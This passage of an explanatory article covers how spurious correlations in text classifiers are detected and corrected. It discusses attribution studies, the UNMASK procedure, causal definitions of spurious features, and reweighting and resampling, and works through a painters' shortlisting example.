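The results also depended on how the gradient was turned into a score. The gradient for a word is a list of numbers, one for each entry in the word's embedding, which must be reduced to a single number. The first row of the table uses the list's length as a vector. Using the average instead gave a precision of only 0.34 to 0.46 on BERT, probably because positive and negative entries cancel out. For example, the list (3, −3) has a vector length of 4.2 but an average of 0. On Wikipedia comments, the one-word cue ranked first when words were scored by vector length, but on average more than 40 places down when they were scored by the mean of the entries.

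These conditions favoured the methods. The planted cue always decided the label, whereas only 70% of the oil painters were shortlisted. A made-up word would also stand out more when highlighted than "oil" would in a painter's biography. Each figure comes from a single training run. Developers can still repeat the procedure on their own data to choose a method, but they first have to decide what kind of cue to plant.

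### When the cue is not in the picture

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested more directly whether explanations can reveal an unsuspected bias, using images instead of text. They trained networks to classify hand X-rays by bone age, knee X-rays by arthritis and dogs by breed. In some training sets, they planted a cue in one class, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other pictures changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

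When the tester knew about the tag and explained a picture containing it, the attributions highlighted the tag. For the bone-age networks, the similarity between the attributions and an ideal map marking only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, on a scale where unrelated pictures score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. None of the attribution methods reliably exposed the blur.

Someone who doesn't know about the tag may be looking at pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues used such pictures to compare the attributions from networks that relied on the tag with those from networks that did not. With three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. The attributions therefore differed, but they could not highlight an absent tag, so a viewer could not have told what was wrong.

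Attributions also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag when it was present even for networks that did not use it. TCAV, which measures how much a network's decisions depend on a concept the user specifies, was less prone to this error, but it can only test concepts that somebody has thought of.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a planted cue.

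| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people who had no warning more cautious, but they gave the faulty classifiers a 3, which is the midpoint of the scale and not a rejection. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifiers. Influential training pictures did not help people tell faulty classifiers from sound ones, which also got a 3. The students in the husky experiment did much better at noticing snow, but the snow was visible in the pictures they were shown.

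Later that year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these similarity scores are hard to interpret and cannot be compared across different kinds of explanation. They replaced the human viewer with a second classifier, which saw one explanation at a time and judged whether the network it explained relied on a planted cue. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, using pictures of simple shapes. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. It was right 72% to 83% of the time when shown attributions and 80% to 89% of the time when shown influential training pictures, compared with 50% for guessing.

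Explanations can therefore contain evidence of a cue that people miss. But the second classifier had learned from 140 networks for which Cardozo and colleagues already knew whether each one used that same cue, and no such collection exists for a preference that nobody suspects.

The details of these results may not carry over to text. The closest counterpart in text to a blurred background is a property such as tone or length, which doesn't belong to any particular word. Bastings and colleagues planted only words, partly because a list of word scores is a natural way to show a word but not a more abstract cue.

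### Suspected words in hate speech

Explanations are more useful when researchers know which words to check. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied hate speech detection with BERT, RoBERTa and two larger language models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. They replaced the identity terms in each comment with terms for another group and measured how much the probability of the predicted label changed. They then checked whether the comments with large changes also had high attributions on their identity terms.

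Explanations from the best methods generally did reveal bias. In one test, the researchers split 4,000 of Qwen3's predictions in half by the size of the gradient on the identity terms. Swapping the group changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with large gradients and 0.09 in the other half. Asking Qwen3 whether its own predictions relied on bias or stereotypes was much less useful. It flagged only 86 of the 4,000, and swapping the group affected those predictions less than the rest.

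Attributions were worse than random choice at picking the fairest version of a model. Wang and colleagues tested this on several versions of each model, most of them adjusted to reduce bias, by choosing the version with the lowest attributions on identity terms. One likely reason for the failure is that adjusting a model also changes its attributions, so a lower score for "Muslim" in one version need not mean that the word matters less there. Swapping the groups mentioned in a separate set of comments was more reliable, and it ranked the versions of the larger models perfectly.

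A developer could also train a model to have low attributions on identity terms, which might hide a preference instead of removing it. Wang and colleagues checked for this in BERT models trained with a penalty on those attributions, similar to the one Kennedy and colleagues used. Explanations based on attention became much worse at identifying the predictions that still depended on the group. Explanations based on masking words or on the length of gradients still worked.

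In all of these tests, the researchers listed the identity terms in advance. If a model also reacted to slang or spelling mistakes, for example, their measurements would not show it.

### Same decisions, different explanations

Even an accurate explanation may apply only to the particular model that a developer trained. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, trained 100 versions of CamemBERT, a French model based on RoBERTa, to tell news from opinion in Belgian press articles. All 100 used the same 8,000 training articles and the same settings, and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines random choices in training, such as the order of the articles.

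Bogaert and colleagues then gave each version the same ten short excerpts, and all 100 versions agreed on the label for eight of them. To explain the decisions, they used a method that traces a prediction back through the network's layers to the words. Unlike LIME, this method always gives the same result for the same network and text, so any differences between explanations of the same text had to come from the networks.

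The researchers measured agreement by correlating each version's word scores with the average scores of the others. With every word included, the average correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion. Agreement was lower for every excerpt when they kept only the highest-scoring word from each explanation. They also asked 42 people to highlight the words behind their own decisions, and agreement among these people fell much less when only their most important words counted.

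This is a problem for discovery because developers are most likely to read the top few words. If "oil" comes first in one network's explanation, "harbour" might come first after retraining with another seed. The networks may rely on different words, or the explanation method may describe some networks badly. Bogaert and colleagues assumed that the method was reasonably accurate but did not test this. In either case, a cue that ranks high across many seeds is more likely to come from the training data than one that ranks high in a single network. The study covers only ten excerpts, one language and one explanation method, so it does not show how large the differences usually are.

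### Turning guesses into tests

UNMASK, the procedure that Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, does not rely on anyone noticing a cue in an explanation. A language model suggests many possible cues, and the procedure tests whether each one occurs in the data and affects the classifier:

1. **Propose.** GPT-4o reads training texts in batches of 40, without their labels, and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. One such pattern is that two sentences share more than two words.
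2. **Clean up.** Another language model, Qwen3, checks that the code matches the description, and GPT-4o corrects faulty code. The program also merges near-duplicates. For sentence pairs, this reduced 625 suggestions to 172.
3. **Filter.** The program runs the code on a sample of 5,000 texts. In 70% of them, it uses Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely such uneven counts would be by chance, and corrects for the number of patterns tested. Patterns that pass must pass again in the other 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. The program keeps the ten that score best on strength, frequency and precision.
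4. **Screen.** The program takes texts where the pattern occurs with a different label from the usual one, and checks whether the classifier still predicts the usual label too often.
5. **Edit.** GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3 labels the new text without seeing the intended answer. The classifier counts as using the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.
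6. **Retrain.** The code sorts the training texts into groups by label and by whether the pattern is present. The program draws equal numbers from each group and retrains only the network's last layer.

For the painters, GPT-4o might suggest "the biography contains the word 'oil'". This feature has an odds ratio of 9.33, so it would easily pass the filter. The screening step would check the 180 rejected oil painters, and the edits would remove "oil" from biographies without otherwise changing how they describe the work. If the network's probability fell, the program would retrain the last layer on 80 biographies from each of the four groups, because the smallest group has 80.

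### Which patterns the classifiers used

On sentence pairs, the edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The results were the same for three random seeds. For example, reducing the word overlap between the sentences lowered the predicted probability that the second followed from the first by an average of 15.0 points. Removing negation words from the second sentence lowered the predicted probability of a contradiction by 7.9 points.

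The pattern that failed for both models was "always" or "every" followed by "never" or "no". Removing it still lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points, about as much as removing some patterns that passed. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that, with only 27 edited pairs, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed (a power of 0.34). They think the models probably do ignore the pattern, but the evidence for this is weak.

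On film reviews, none of the 13 testable patterns passed, and the average change was less than one percentage point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because the patterns were sentiment words, which are part of the task. Another possible reason is that the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so a review that lost the word "terrible" still had to express disapproval in other words. BERT may use "terrible" when it is present and classify the review equally well without it.

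On online comments, all ten patterns passed for both models when GPT-4o could remove several at once. Nine also passed for BERT when GPT-4o removed them one at a time. Six of the ten involved identity terms, and together they covered six of the eight identities marked by hand in the dataset, all but "male" and "female". Another pattern was frequent use of "you", which could not have been found from the hand-marked identities.

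These results show that a correlation in the data or a high attribution does not establish that a model uses a feature, so its use needs a separate test. BERT used three patterns in the training data that RoBERTa did not, and attributions highlighted hospital tags even for image networks that did not use them. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first half of their procedure on RewardBench 2, a collection of human preferences between answers. When a prompt asked for personal information, answers with a refusal phrase were much more likely to be preferred (odds ratio 161). They did not test a reward model, so this finding describes only the data.

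### Did finding the patterns help to remove them?

Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's last layer on online comments using groups found in different ways. The table shows accuracy averaged over three seeds. The result for hand-labelled groups comes from earlier work by Kirichenko and colleagues.

| How the groups were found | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No groups (ordinary training) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
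| Ten words most associated with a label | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| Associated words that passed the UNMASK filter | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o's suggestions without the filter | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| UNMASK, nine patterns confirmed one at a time | 71.8% | 91.0% |
| Hand-labelled groups | 70.1% | Not reported |

UNMASK did about as well as hand labelling, since its result varied by about two points between seeds. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 72.1%. The ten most associated words were all insults, so groups based on them missed the identities. Most of UNMASK's advantage came from proposing and filtering patterns. BERT still reached 70.7% with all ten patterns, including the one that failed the stricter edit test.

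The same retraining made BERT worse on sentence pairs, lowering its worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that changing only the last layer cannot correct these patterns because of how they are spread over three labels. They had more success when they trained a small model on the patterns alone and combined it with BERT during training, giving more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, a test designed to expose reliance on word overlap, from 52.4% to 65.0%.

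### What the tests cannot find

UNMASK's main limit is that every pattern must be a true-or-false calculation on the text. Code can check for words, length or overlap, but Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the procedure cannot detect topic or style. If a network favoured biographies with the tone of a gallery catalogue, UNMASK might find a few typical phrases but would miss the tone. Sparse autoencoders and clusters of explanations do not require patterns to be written as code, but someone still has to recognise what a feature or cluster represents.

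The procedure also depends on which patterns the language model suggests. Researchers had described the word-overlap and negation patterns years earlier, so GPT-4o's training data may have included them. An open-weight model used in its place suggested nine of the same ten patterns, but its training data could have included the same research. Finding known patterns again is only modest evidence that either model would find one that nobody has described.

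The edits are also imperfect. A reviewer checked 100 of them and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. Even a correct edit can change other things in the text, and GPT-4o often removed several patterns together, so the measured effect may overstate the importance of any one pattern.

Finally, UNMASK can confirm that a classifier uses a pattern without showing that the classifier is wrong to use it. On online comments, removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of toxicity by about 67 points. Insults should raise the score, yet the procedure listed them alongside the names of religions and ethnic groups.

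## When is a surprising preference a mistake?

After an edit test confirms that a classifier uses a feature, someone still has to decide whether it should. Surprise is a poor guide to whether a feature is spurious, because it depends on what people expect rather than on how the feature relates to the task. In reviews of car products, for example, the word "fit" counts towards an unfavourable label, which looks like an error but has a sound reason. Few people would be surprised if "Spielberg" counted towards a favourable label for a film review, yet *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses the name as an example of an irrelevant feature. Replacing it in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" doesn't change the reviewer's opinion.

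Some researchers judge models by a human standard. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang reviewed, 53 objected to correlations that a person would not use for the same task, and 80 objected to correlations that cause harm. Bell and Wang criticise the human standard because nobody has a complete account of how people do things like recognise objects, and because perception varies between cultures. They also point out that a correlation can be useful without being causal. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a model might predict the tides reasonably well from the brightness, even though the brightness does not affect the tides.

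### Sound reasons for strange words

The "fit" example comes from *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024). Buyers expect a car part to fit, so they tend to mention fit only when the part doesn't. "Problems" counts towards a positive label because satisfied buyers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". "Minutes" counts as positive in reviews of car products, where it usually describes a quick installation, but as negative in reviews of pet products, where it usually describes how soon something broke.

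Qu and colleagues trained a logistic regression for each of five product categories, using 200,000 one-star and five-star Amazon reviews per category. Every classifier had an F1 score of at least 0.90 on 10,000 other reviews, so these associations were not accidents of the training data. To find puzzling words automatically, the researchers used BART, an older language model, to estimate how likely each heavily weighted word was to be positive, and looked for words where the estimate was inconclusive or contradicted the weight. BART's estimates for 600 words had a correlation of 0.91 with people's judgements.

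Each of 300 people then saw four puzzling words. For each word, participants chose a sentiment, listed situations in which a reviewer might use the word that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. One group of 50 had no help. The other groups saw example reviews, common phrases containing the word, a pie chart of how often the word occurred with each label, or a combination. The table shows which groups did significantly better than the group without help.

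| Help provided | Chose the right sentiment | Also accepted the word as evidence | Listed valid situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without help, people chose the right sentiment 50% of the time and also accepted the word 25% of the time, no better than guessing. The pie chart alone led people to accept a word without being able to explain it, and they found the chart no more understandable or trustworthy than no help. Both combinations improved those ratings, but none of the help made people more confident in their answers.

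The study included only words that the classifiers needed, so accepting a word was always correct. The study therefore doesn't show whether the same help would lead people to reject a bad feature. A pie chart for "oil" would look the same whatever caused the skew, but a developer who read the biographies might notice where they came from.

### A true pattern that was dangerous to use

A preference can also be accurate and still do harm. The best-known example comes from patient records rather than text. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One system learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these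 patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk below that of other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk is much higher, and acting on the prediction would have denied them that care.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had a 0.86 probability of giving a higher risk score to a patient who died than to one who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team chose logistic regression anyway. They knew how to fix the asthma problem in a network, for instance by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what other patterns like it the network had learned. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could correct it by changing the weight for asthma.

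Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that adds up a separate, readable score for each feature and for some pairs of features. They used one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model again treated asthma as a sign of low risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

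Testing on held-out patients would not expose this mistake, because the asthmatic patients among them had also received intensive care. Resampling the records until asthma no longer predicted survival would not fully correct it either. The model would then give asthma a weight of about zero, but a model used to decide who can be sent home should treat asthma as raising the risk of death. Resampling can't supply the missing information about how asthmatic patients fare without intensive care.

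### What if the feature had been different?

Causal accounts of spuriousness are based on whether the correct label would change if the feature changed and everything else stayed the same. If it would not, the label is invariant to the feature. Eisenstein contrasts invariance with informativeness. A feature is informative if knowing it changes the probability of the label.

Eisenstein shows that neither property settles the other, using invented reviews of pizza and sushi:

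P(pizza and favourable) = P(sushi and unfavourable) = (1 + α)/4

P(pizza and unfavourable) = P(sushi and favourable) = (1 − α)/4

If α is 0.4, 70% of pizza reviews are favourable but only 30% of sushi reviews are. The food therefore helps predict the label, but changing "pizza" to "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the review favourable. Balancing the data so that α is zero removes the link between the food and the label, but keeps the link between "delicious" and a favourable label, which comes from the word's meaning.

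Suppose that half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones contain a negation, as in "wasn't disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" then predicts the label by itself, but removing or replacing either word can reverse the label. Eisenstein recommends focusing on features that help predict the label even though changing them would not change it. This covers fewer features than the competency argument of Gardner and colleagues, which counts every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious.

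Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities to describe how much a feature matters to the correct label:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different, among texts that have both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among texts that have neither.

Necessity and sufficiency are both near zero for "Spielberg". For "not" in sentence pairs, necessity is high. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a sentence saying that the differential adds up over time, but with the "not" blanked out, nobody could tell whether it does. Sufficiency is low because many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. A good classifier should ignore "Spielberg", but it has to use "not" together with the words around it.

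This difference affects what balancing can achieve. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on sentence pairs in which a feature was always present or always absent, with equal numbers of each label, then tested it on pairs of the other kind. When the feature was a meaningless "!!" at the end, accuracy was similar on both kinds. When the feature was word overlap, models trained on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. Classifying pairs with little overlap often requires other knowledge, such as the fact that northern Canada is cold. Removing information about word overlap from the model's internal representation also reduced accuracy sharply, while removing information about "!!" had little effect.

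The right correction also depends on how the feature and the label came to be linked, as Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. The text can influence the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, or the label can influence the text, as when the type of product affects what reviewers write. A property such as sentiment may be linked to the label because they share a cause, or because both affect which texts enter the dataset, which is called selection. For example, if a collection includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror will be associated with high ratings.

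Veitch and colleagues proved that a classifier that ignores the property must meet one of two conditions, depending on how the data arose:

| How the data arose | Condition on the classifier's scores |
|---|---|
| Text influences label, and the link comes from a common cause | Same distribution with and without the property |
| Text influences label, and the link comes from selection | Same distribution with and without the property, within each label |
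| Label influences text | Same distribution with and without the property, within each label |

Selection also requires that the property add nothing useful once its link with the label is gone. In general, a classifier can't meet both the overall condition and the within-label condition.

To test the theory, Veitch and colleagues trained BERT on Amazon reviews with a penalty for breaking one of the conditions. They then swapped favourable and unfavourable adjectives in the reviews and measured how much the predictions changed. The penalty that matched the origin of the data made BERT less sensitive to the swaps. When BERT had to predict whether a product had a "clothing" tag, a task in which the label influenced the text, the mismatched penalty made it more sensitive than it was with no penalty.

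### Three stories behind the painters' table

In the painters' table, the jury shortlisted 420 of 600 oil painters and 80 of 400 watercolourists. These counts have at least three possible explanations, which call for different responses. Suppose in each case that the biographies describe the work well enough for a classifier to judge its quality.

**The archive oversampled an oil prize.** The jury shortlisted 20% of the painters in each medium, 45 of 225 in oil and 80 of 400 in watercolour. The archive then added 375 shortlisted painters from a separate prize for oil painting but none of that prize's rejected entrants. The medium never affected a decision, so the preference for oil is a mistake. Resampling can correct it, and the best way is to remove the 375 additions. Dropping 375 of the shortlisted oil painters at random would also equalise the shortlisting rates, but about 40 of the 45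 who remained would come from the separate prize. The classifier could then learn to prefer other traces of that prize, such as its name.

**The jury favoured oil.** The 1,000 biographies cover all the entrants, and the work is equally good in both media, but the jury shortlisted the best 70% of the oil painters and the best 20% of the watercolourists. Of the 420 shortlisted oil painters, 300 would have missed the standard for watercolour, so oil's probability of necessity is 300/420, or 0.71. Of the 320 rejected watercolourists, 200 would have met the standard for oil, so its probability of sufficiency is 200/320, or 0.63. If the archive had caused the skew, both probabilities would be zero, although the table would look the same.

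Whether this preference is a mistake depends on the classifier's purpose. If the classifier is meant to forecast this jury's decisions, the preference is correct, and resampling would make the forecasts worse. The preference is a mistake if the classifier is meant to find good painters, but resampling does not change the jury's labels. Suppose the best half of the painters in each medium deserved a place. Then 120 of the shortlisted oil painters should have been rejected, and 120 of the rejected watercolourists should have been shortlisted. If the developer keeps 80 biographies from each of the four groups, about 53 of the 320 labels will still be wrong, all in oil's favour. A classifier that can judge quality could still learn a lower standard for oil from these labels. The developer needs new labels from people who apply one standard to both media.

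**Oil painters submitted stronger work.** The jury applied one standard, and a larger share of oil painters met it, perhaps because the best art school teaches only oil. The classifier may then have no preference to correct. If it can judge the quality of the work from the biography, it will give oil about zero weight, and oil painters will score higher on average only because their work is better.

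Balancing the groups would introduce a preference for watercolour. It divides an oil painter's odds of being shortlisted, relative to those of an equally good watercolourist, by the odds ratio of 9.33, which subtracts 2.23 from the weight on oil. The weight here starts at zero, so it would fall to −2.23. If the archive had caused the skew, and the added painters were otherwise like the jury's own choices, the weight would start at 2.23 and balancing would bring it to zero. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their method, which is that their penalties discard more information than they need to when the useful part of a text is itself correlated with the unwanted property.

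If the biographies contained little information about quality, the classifier would use oil as a substitute. Its predictions would be right on average but unfair to strong watercolourists, and better descriptions of the work would help more than resampling.

### What to check before changing the data

1. Does the classifier use the feature? Ravuru and Srivastava tried to correct BERT for sentiment words in film reviews that it had not measurably depended on. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups changed its accuracy only from 92.07% to 91.85%.
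2. What do the texts say? Read examples with each label alongside the counts. This is how a developer would learn that "fit" usually means "didn't fit".
3. Should changing the feature change the correct label? *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant and check that the prediction stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which make a small change that should reverse the label. Swapping "Spielberg" for another director is an invariance test. For a word like "not", the developer should also keep the word and vary its context, although new contexts can be hard for other reasons. On pairs with high word overlap where the second sentence did not follow from the first, Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa was right 93.6% of the time on ordinary data but only 56.2% on HANS, which uses constructions that are rare in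 the training data.
4. Does the skew appear within each source? If the archive had added the oil prize, the main prize alone would show a rate of 20% for both media.
5. Would new labels show the same skew? Ask people to judge a sample of the work by one standard. Similar rates for both media would suggest that the jury favoured oil, while a gap like the original one would suggest that the oil painters' work was stronger.
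6. What will people do with the scores? If a low risk score means that a patient goes home, records of patients who stayed in hospital may be the wrong guide.

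## How is training data resampled to remove a preference?

Suppose the painters' archive did add shortlisted oil painters from a separate prize, but nobody recorded which biographies it added. The developer can't delete the additions, so the next best remedy is to change how often, or how heavily, training uses each of the 1,000 biographies. The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Define the feature. "Works mainly in oil" is better than "contains the word 'oil'", which would include a watercolourist who paints oil rigs.
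2. Mark the feature in every training text. A word search is cheap, but it misses a biography that mentions only linseed and canvas. People or a language model can read for meaning, at a higher cost.
3. Sort the texts into groups by label and feature. The painters form four.
4. Choose a target size for each group. The share of shortlisted painters should come out the same for oil as for watercolour.
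5. Drop, repeat or reweight texts to reach the target.
6. Retrain the classifier.
7. Repeat the test that exposed the preference, such as swapping "oil" for "watercolour", on new biographies.

The developer changes only the training texts. A test set from the same archive still contains the extra prizewinners, so successfully removing the preference can lower the test score. Worst-group accuracy is a better measure of whether the resampling worked.

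### Expected over observed

Reweighting keeps every text but makes some count more in the loss. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed a simple way to choose the weights, which they called reweighing. They divide the number of texts a group would contain if the feature and the label were unrelated by the number it actually contains:

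weight = (texts with the feature value × texts with the label) / (all texts × texts with both)

In the paper's example, four of five male job applicants and two of five female applicants succeeded. Each successful woman gets a weight of 1.5, and the only rejected man gets a weight of 2.

Half of the painters were shortlisted, so 300 of the 600 oil painters would have been shortlisted if the medium made no difference. In the data, 420 were, so each shortlisted oil painter gets a weight of 300/420, or 0.71.

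| Group | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, shortlisted | 420 | 300 | 0.71 |
| Oil, rejected | 180 | 300 | 1.67 |
| Watercolour, shortlisted | 80 | 200 | 2.50 |
| Watercolour, rejected | 320 | 200 | 0.63 |

With these weights, training treats the groups as if they had the expected numbers. The weight that the medium-only model learns for oil is then

w = ln[(300/300) / (200/200)] = ln(1) = 0

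and the model gives every painter a probability of 0.50. The weighted data still have 60% oil painters and 50% shortlisted painters, as before.

The two media do not move equally far. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, show that, in a logistic regression that includes the feature, reweighing shifts the score of every text with a given feature value by

log-odds of the label overall − log-odds of the label among texts with that value

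The oil painters' scores fall by 0.85 and the watercolourists' rise by 1.39, which together cancel the weight of 2.23. The watercolourists' scores move further because there are fewer watercolourists, so the overall rate is further from theirs. The change is harmless if the skew came from the archive, but it can cause errors if the watercolourists' rate really was different.

### Dropping and repeating texts

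Some learning algorithms can't use weights, and many developers find it easier to change the dataset. The simplest target is groups of equal size. Subsampling removes texts until every group is the size of the smallest, and oversampling repeats texts until every group is the size of the largest.

| Group | Original | Subsampled | Oversampled | Average copies of each text when oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
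| Oil, shortlisted | 420 | 80 | 420 | 1 |
| Oil, rejected | 180 | 80 | 420 | 2.3 |
| Watercolour, shortlisted | 80 | 80 | 420 | 5.3 |
| Watercolour, rejected | 320 | 80 | 420 | 1.3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 320 | 1,680 | |

Either method reduces the medium-only model's weight for oil to zero. Subsampling removes 680 biographies, including those of 340 of the 420 shortlisted oil painters, so a larger model loses much of what it could have learned about good work. Oversampling keeps every biography but repeats each shortlisted watercolourist's about five times, always with the same label, so a network can easily memorise phrases from it.

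Kamiran and Calders describe a compromise that keeps the dataset at its original size. In the painters example, it would drop the biographies of 120 shortlisted oil painters and 120 rejected watercolourists, then duplicate 120 biographies in each of the other two groups. The developer can choose the biographies at random or use preferential sampling, which picks borderline cases. A first model scores everyone, and the method drops the shortlisted oil painters with the lowest scores and the rejected watercolourists with the highest. If the jury favoured oil, these painters' results are the most likely to have depended on their medium.

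They also describe a more drastic method, massaging, which changes labels instead of group sizes. The number of labels to change in each direction is the difference between the two shortlisting rates, multiplied by the sizes of the two groups and divided by the total:

0.5 × 600 × 400 / 1,000 = 120

Massaging would relabel the 120 lowest-scoring shortlisted oil painters as rejected and the 120 highest-scoring rejected watercolourists as shortlisted. If the jury had applied a lower standard to oil, it would have mislabelled 120 painters in each medium, so massaging could correct labels that resampling leaves wrong. If the archive had caused the skew, the jury's labels would be correct and massaging would introduce errors.

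### Why weights and dropped texts can have different effects

Giving a text a weight of five has the same effect on the total loss as including it five times. Subsampling is not equivalent to these methods, although it produces the same proportions. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) explains why.

If a linear model can classify every training text correctly and nothing limits the size of its weights, long training leads to the boundary between labels that is as far as possible from the nearest texts on each side. Multiplying a text's loss by five doesn't change the text's position, so the boundary ends up in the same place. Dropping texts can move the boundary by removing some of the texts nearest to it. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) adds that unequal group sizes skew this boundary and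 that subsampling restores the symmetry. A larger group tends to contain more extreme examples, which push the boundary towards the smaller group.

Large networks can often fit all their training data, so reweighting usually needs a penalty on large network weights or early stopping. Stopping early also makes reweighting more like subsampling. For example, if training draws 1,000 biographies with replacement, 250 from each group on average, and then stops, the network will have trained on about 77 of the 80 shortlisted watercolourists but only about 189 of the 420 shortlisted oil painters.

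The weights can also change during training. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which Sagawa and colleagues used on sentence pairs, keeps raising the weight of whichever groups have the highest loss. A group that the model classifies easily then loses influence, even if it is small. Like the other methods so far, this one requires every training text to be marked with its group.

### Balancing labels or balancing groups

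Balancing only the labels is much easier, because the developer already has them. This would change nothing for the painters, because 500 were shortlisted and 500 rejected. Every painter would have a weight of 1, and oil would keep its weight of 2.23.

Unequal numbers of the two labels would not change this conclusion for the one-feature model. If the developer doubled the number of shortlisted painters, the odds of being shortlisted would double in both media. This would change only the constant b, and the odds ratio would still be 9.33.

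The sentence pairs in MultiNLI have the same problem as the painters. The three labels are almost equally common, with 68,622 to 68,897 pairs each by Idrissi and colleagues' counts, but contradictions make up 76% of the pairs with a negation word in the second sentence and only 30% of the others. Subsampling all six combinations of label and negation to the size of the smallest, 1,521 pairs, would leave 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs.

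Balancing labels can still help a network when the smallest groups share the rarer label. In the CivilComments dataset of online comments, toxic comments make up 11% of the training data. Balancing the labels gives toxic comments more influence on training, whether or not they mention an identity, so the network is more likely to learn what distinguishes them. Balancing doesn't remove the correlation between toxicity and mentions of identity.

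When the labels are unequal, the developer also has to choose between reweighing and equal groups. The CivilComments counts show how different the results can be:

| Group | Comments | Reweighing weight | Number kept if subsampled equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity mentioned, toxic | 17,784 | 0.69 | 12,731 |
| Identity mentioned, harmless | 90,337 | 1.06 | 12,731 |
| No identity mentioned, toxic | 12,731 | 1.43 | 12,731 |
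| No identity mentioned, harmless | 148,186 | 0.96 | 12,731 |

Reweighing makes 11% of the comments toxic, both among those that mention an identity and among those that don't, and the weights stay close to 1. Equal groups raise that figure to 50% and, with subsampling, leave only 19% of the comments. Both targets remove the link with identity, but a classifier trained on half-toxic data will flag more comments unless the developer adjusts its threshold. However, *FairBalance* (2021) shows that equal groups meet a sufficient condition for similar error rates, by a smoothed measure, with and without the feature. Reweighing meets that condition only when the labels are equally common.

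### Adding a second cue

The weights for the medium do little about membership of the artists' association. Suppose the 100 members are divided as follows:

| Painters | Shortlisted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, member | 84 | 6 |
| Oil, non-member | 336 | 174 |
| Watercolour, member | 6 | 4 |
| Watercolour, non-member | 74 | 316 |

Before reweighting, 90% of members were shortlisted. After it, the shortlisted members count as 84 × 0.71 + 6 × 2.50 = 75 painters and the rejected members as 6 × 1.67 + 4 × 0.63 = 12.5, so the shortlisted share is 75/87.5, or about 86%. In a model given only membership, its weight falls from 2.38 to 1.93, so membership is still a strong cue for a classifier that can no longer use oil.

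A model given both features would also learn a small weight against oil (about −0.12). The reweighted data have the same shortlisting rate for both media, but more of the oil painters are members. Among non-members, the rate is 45% for oil and 48% for watercolour.

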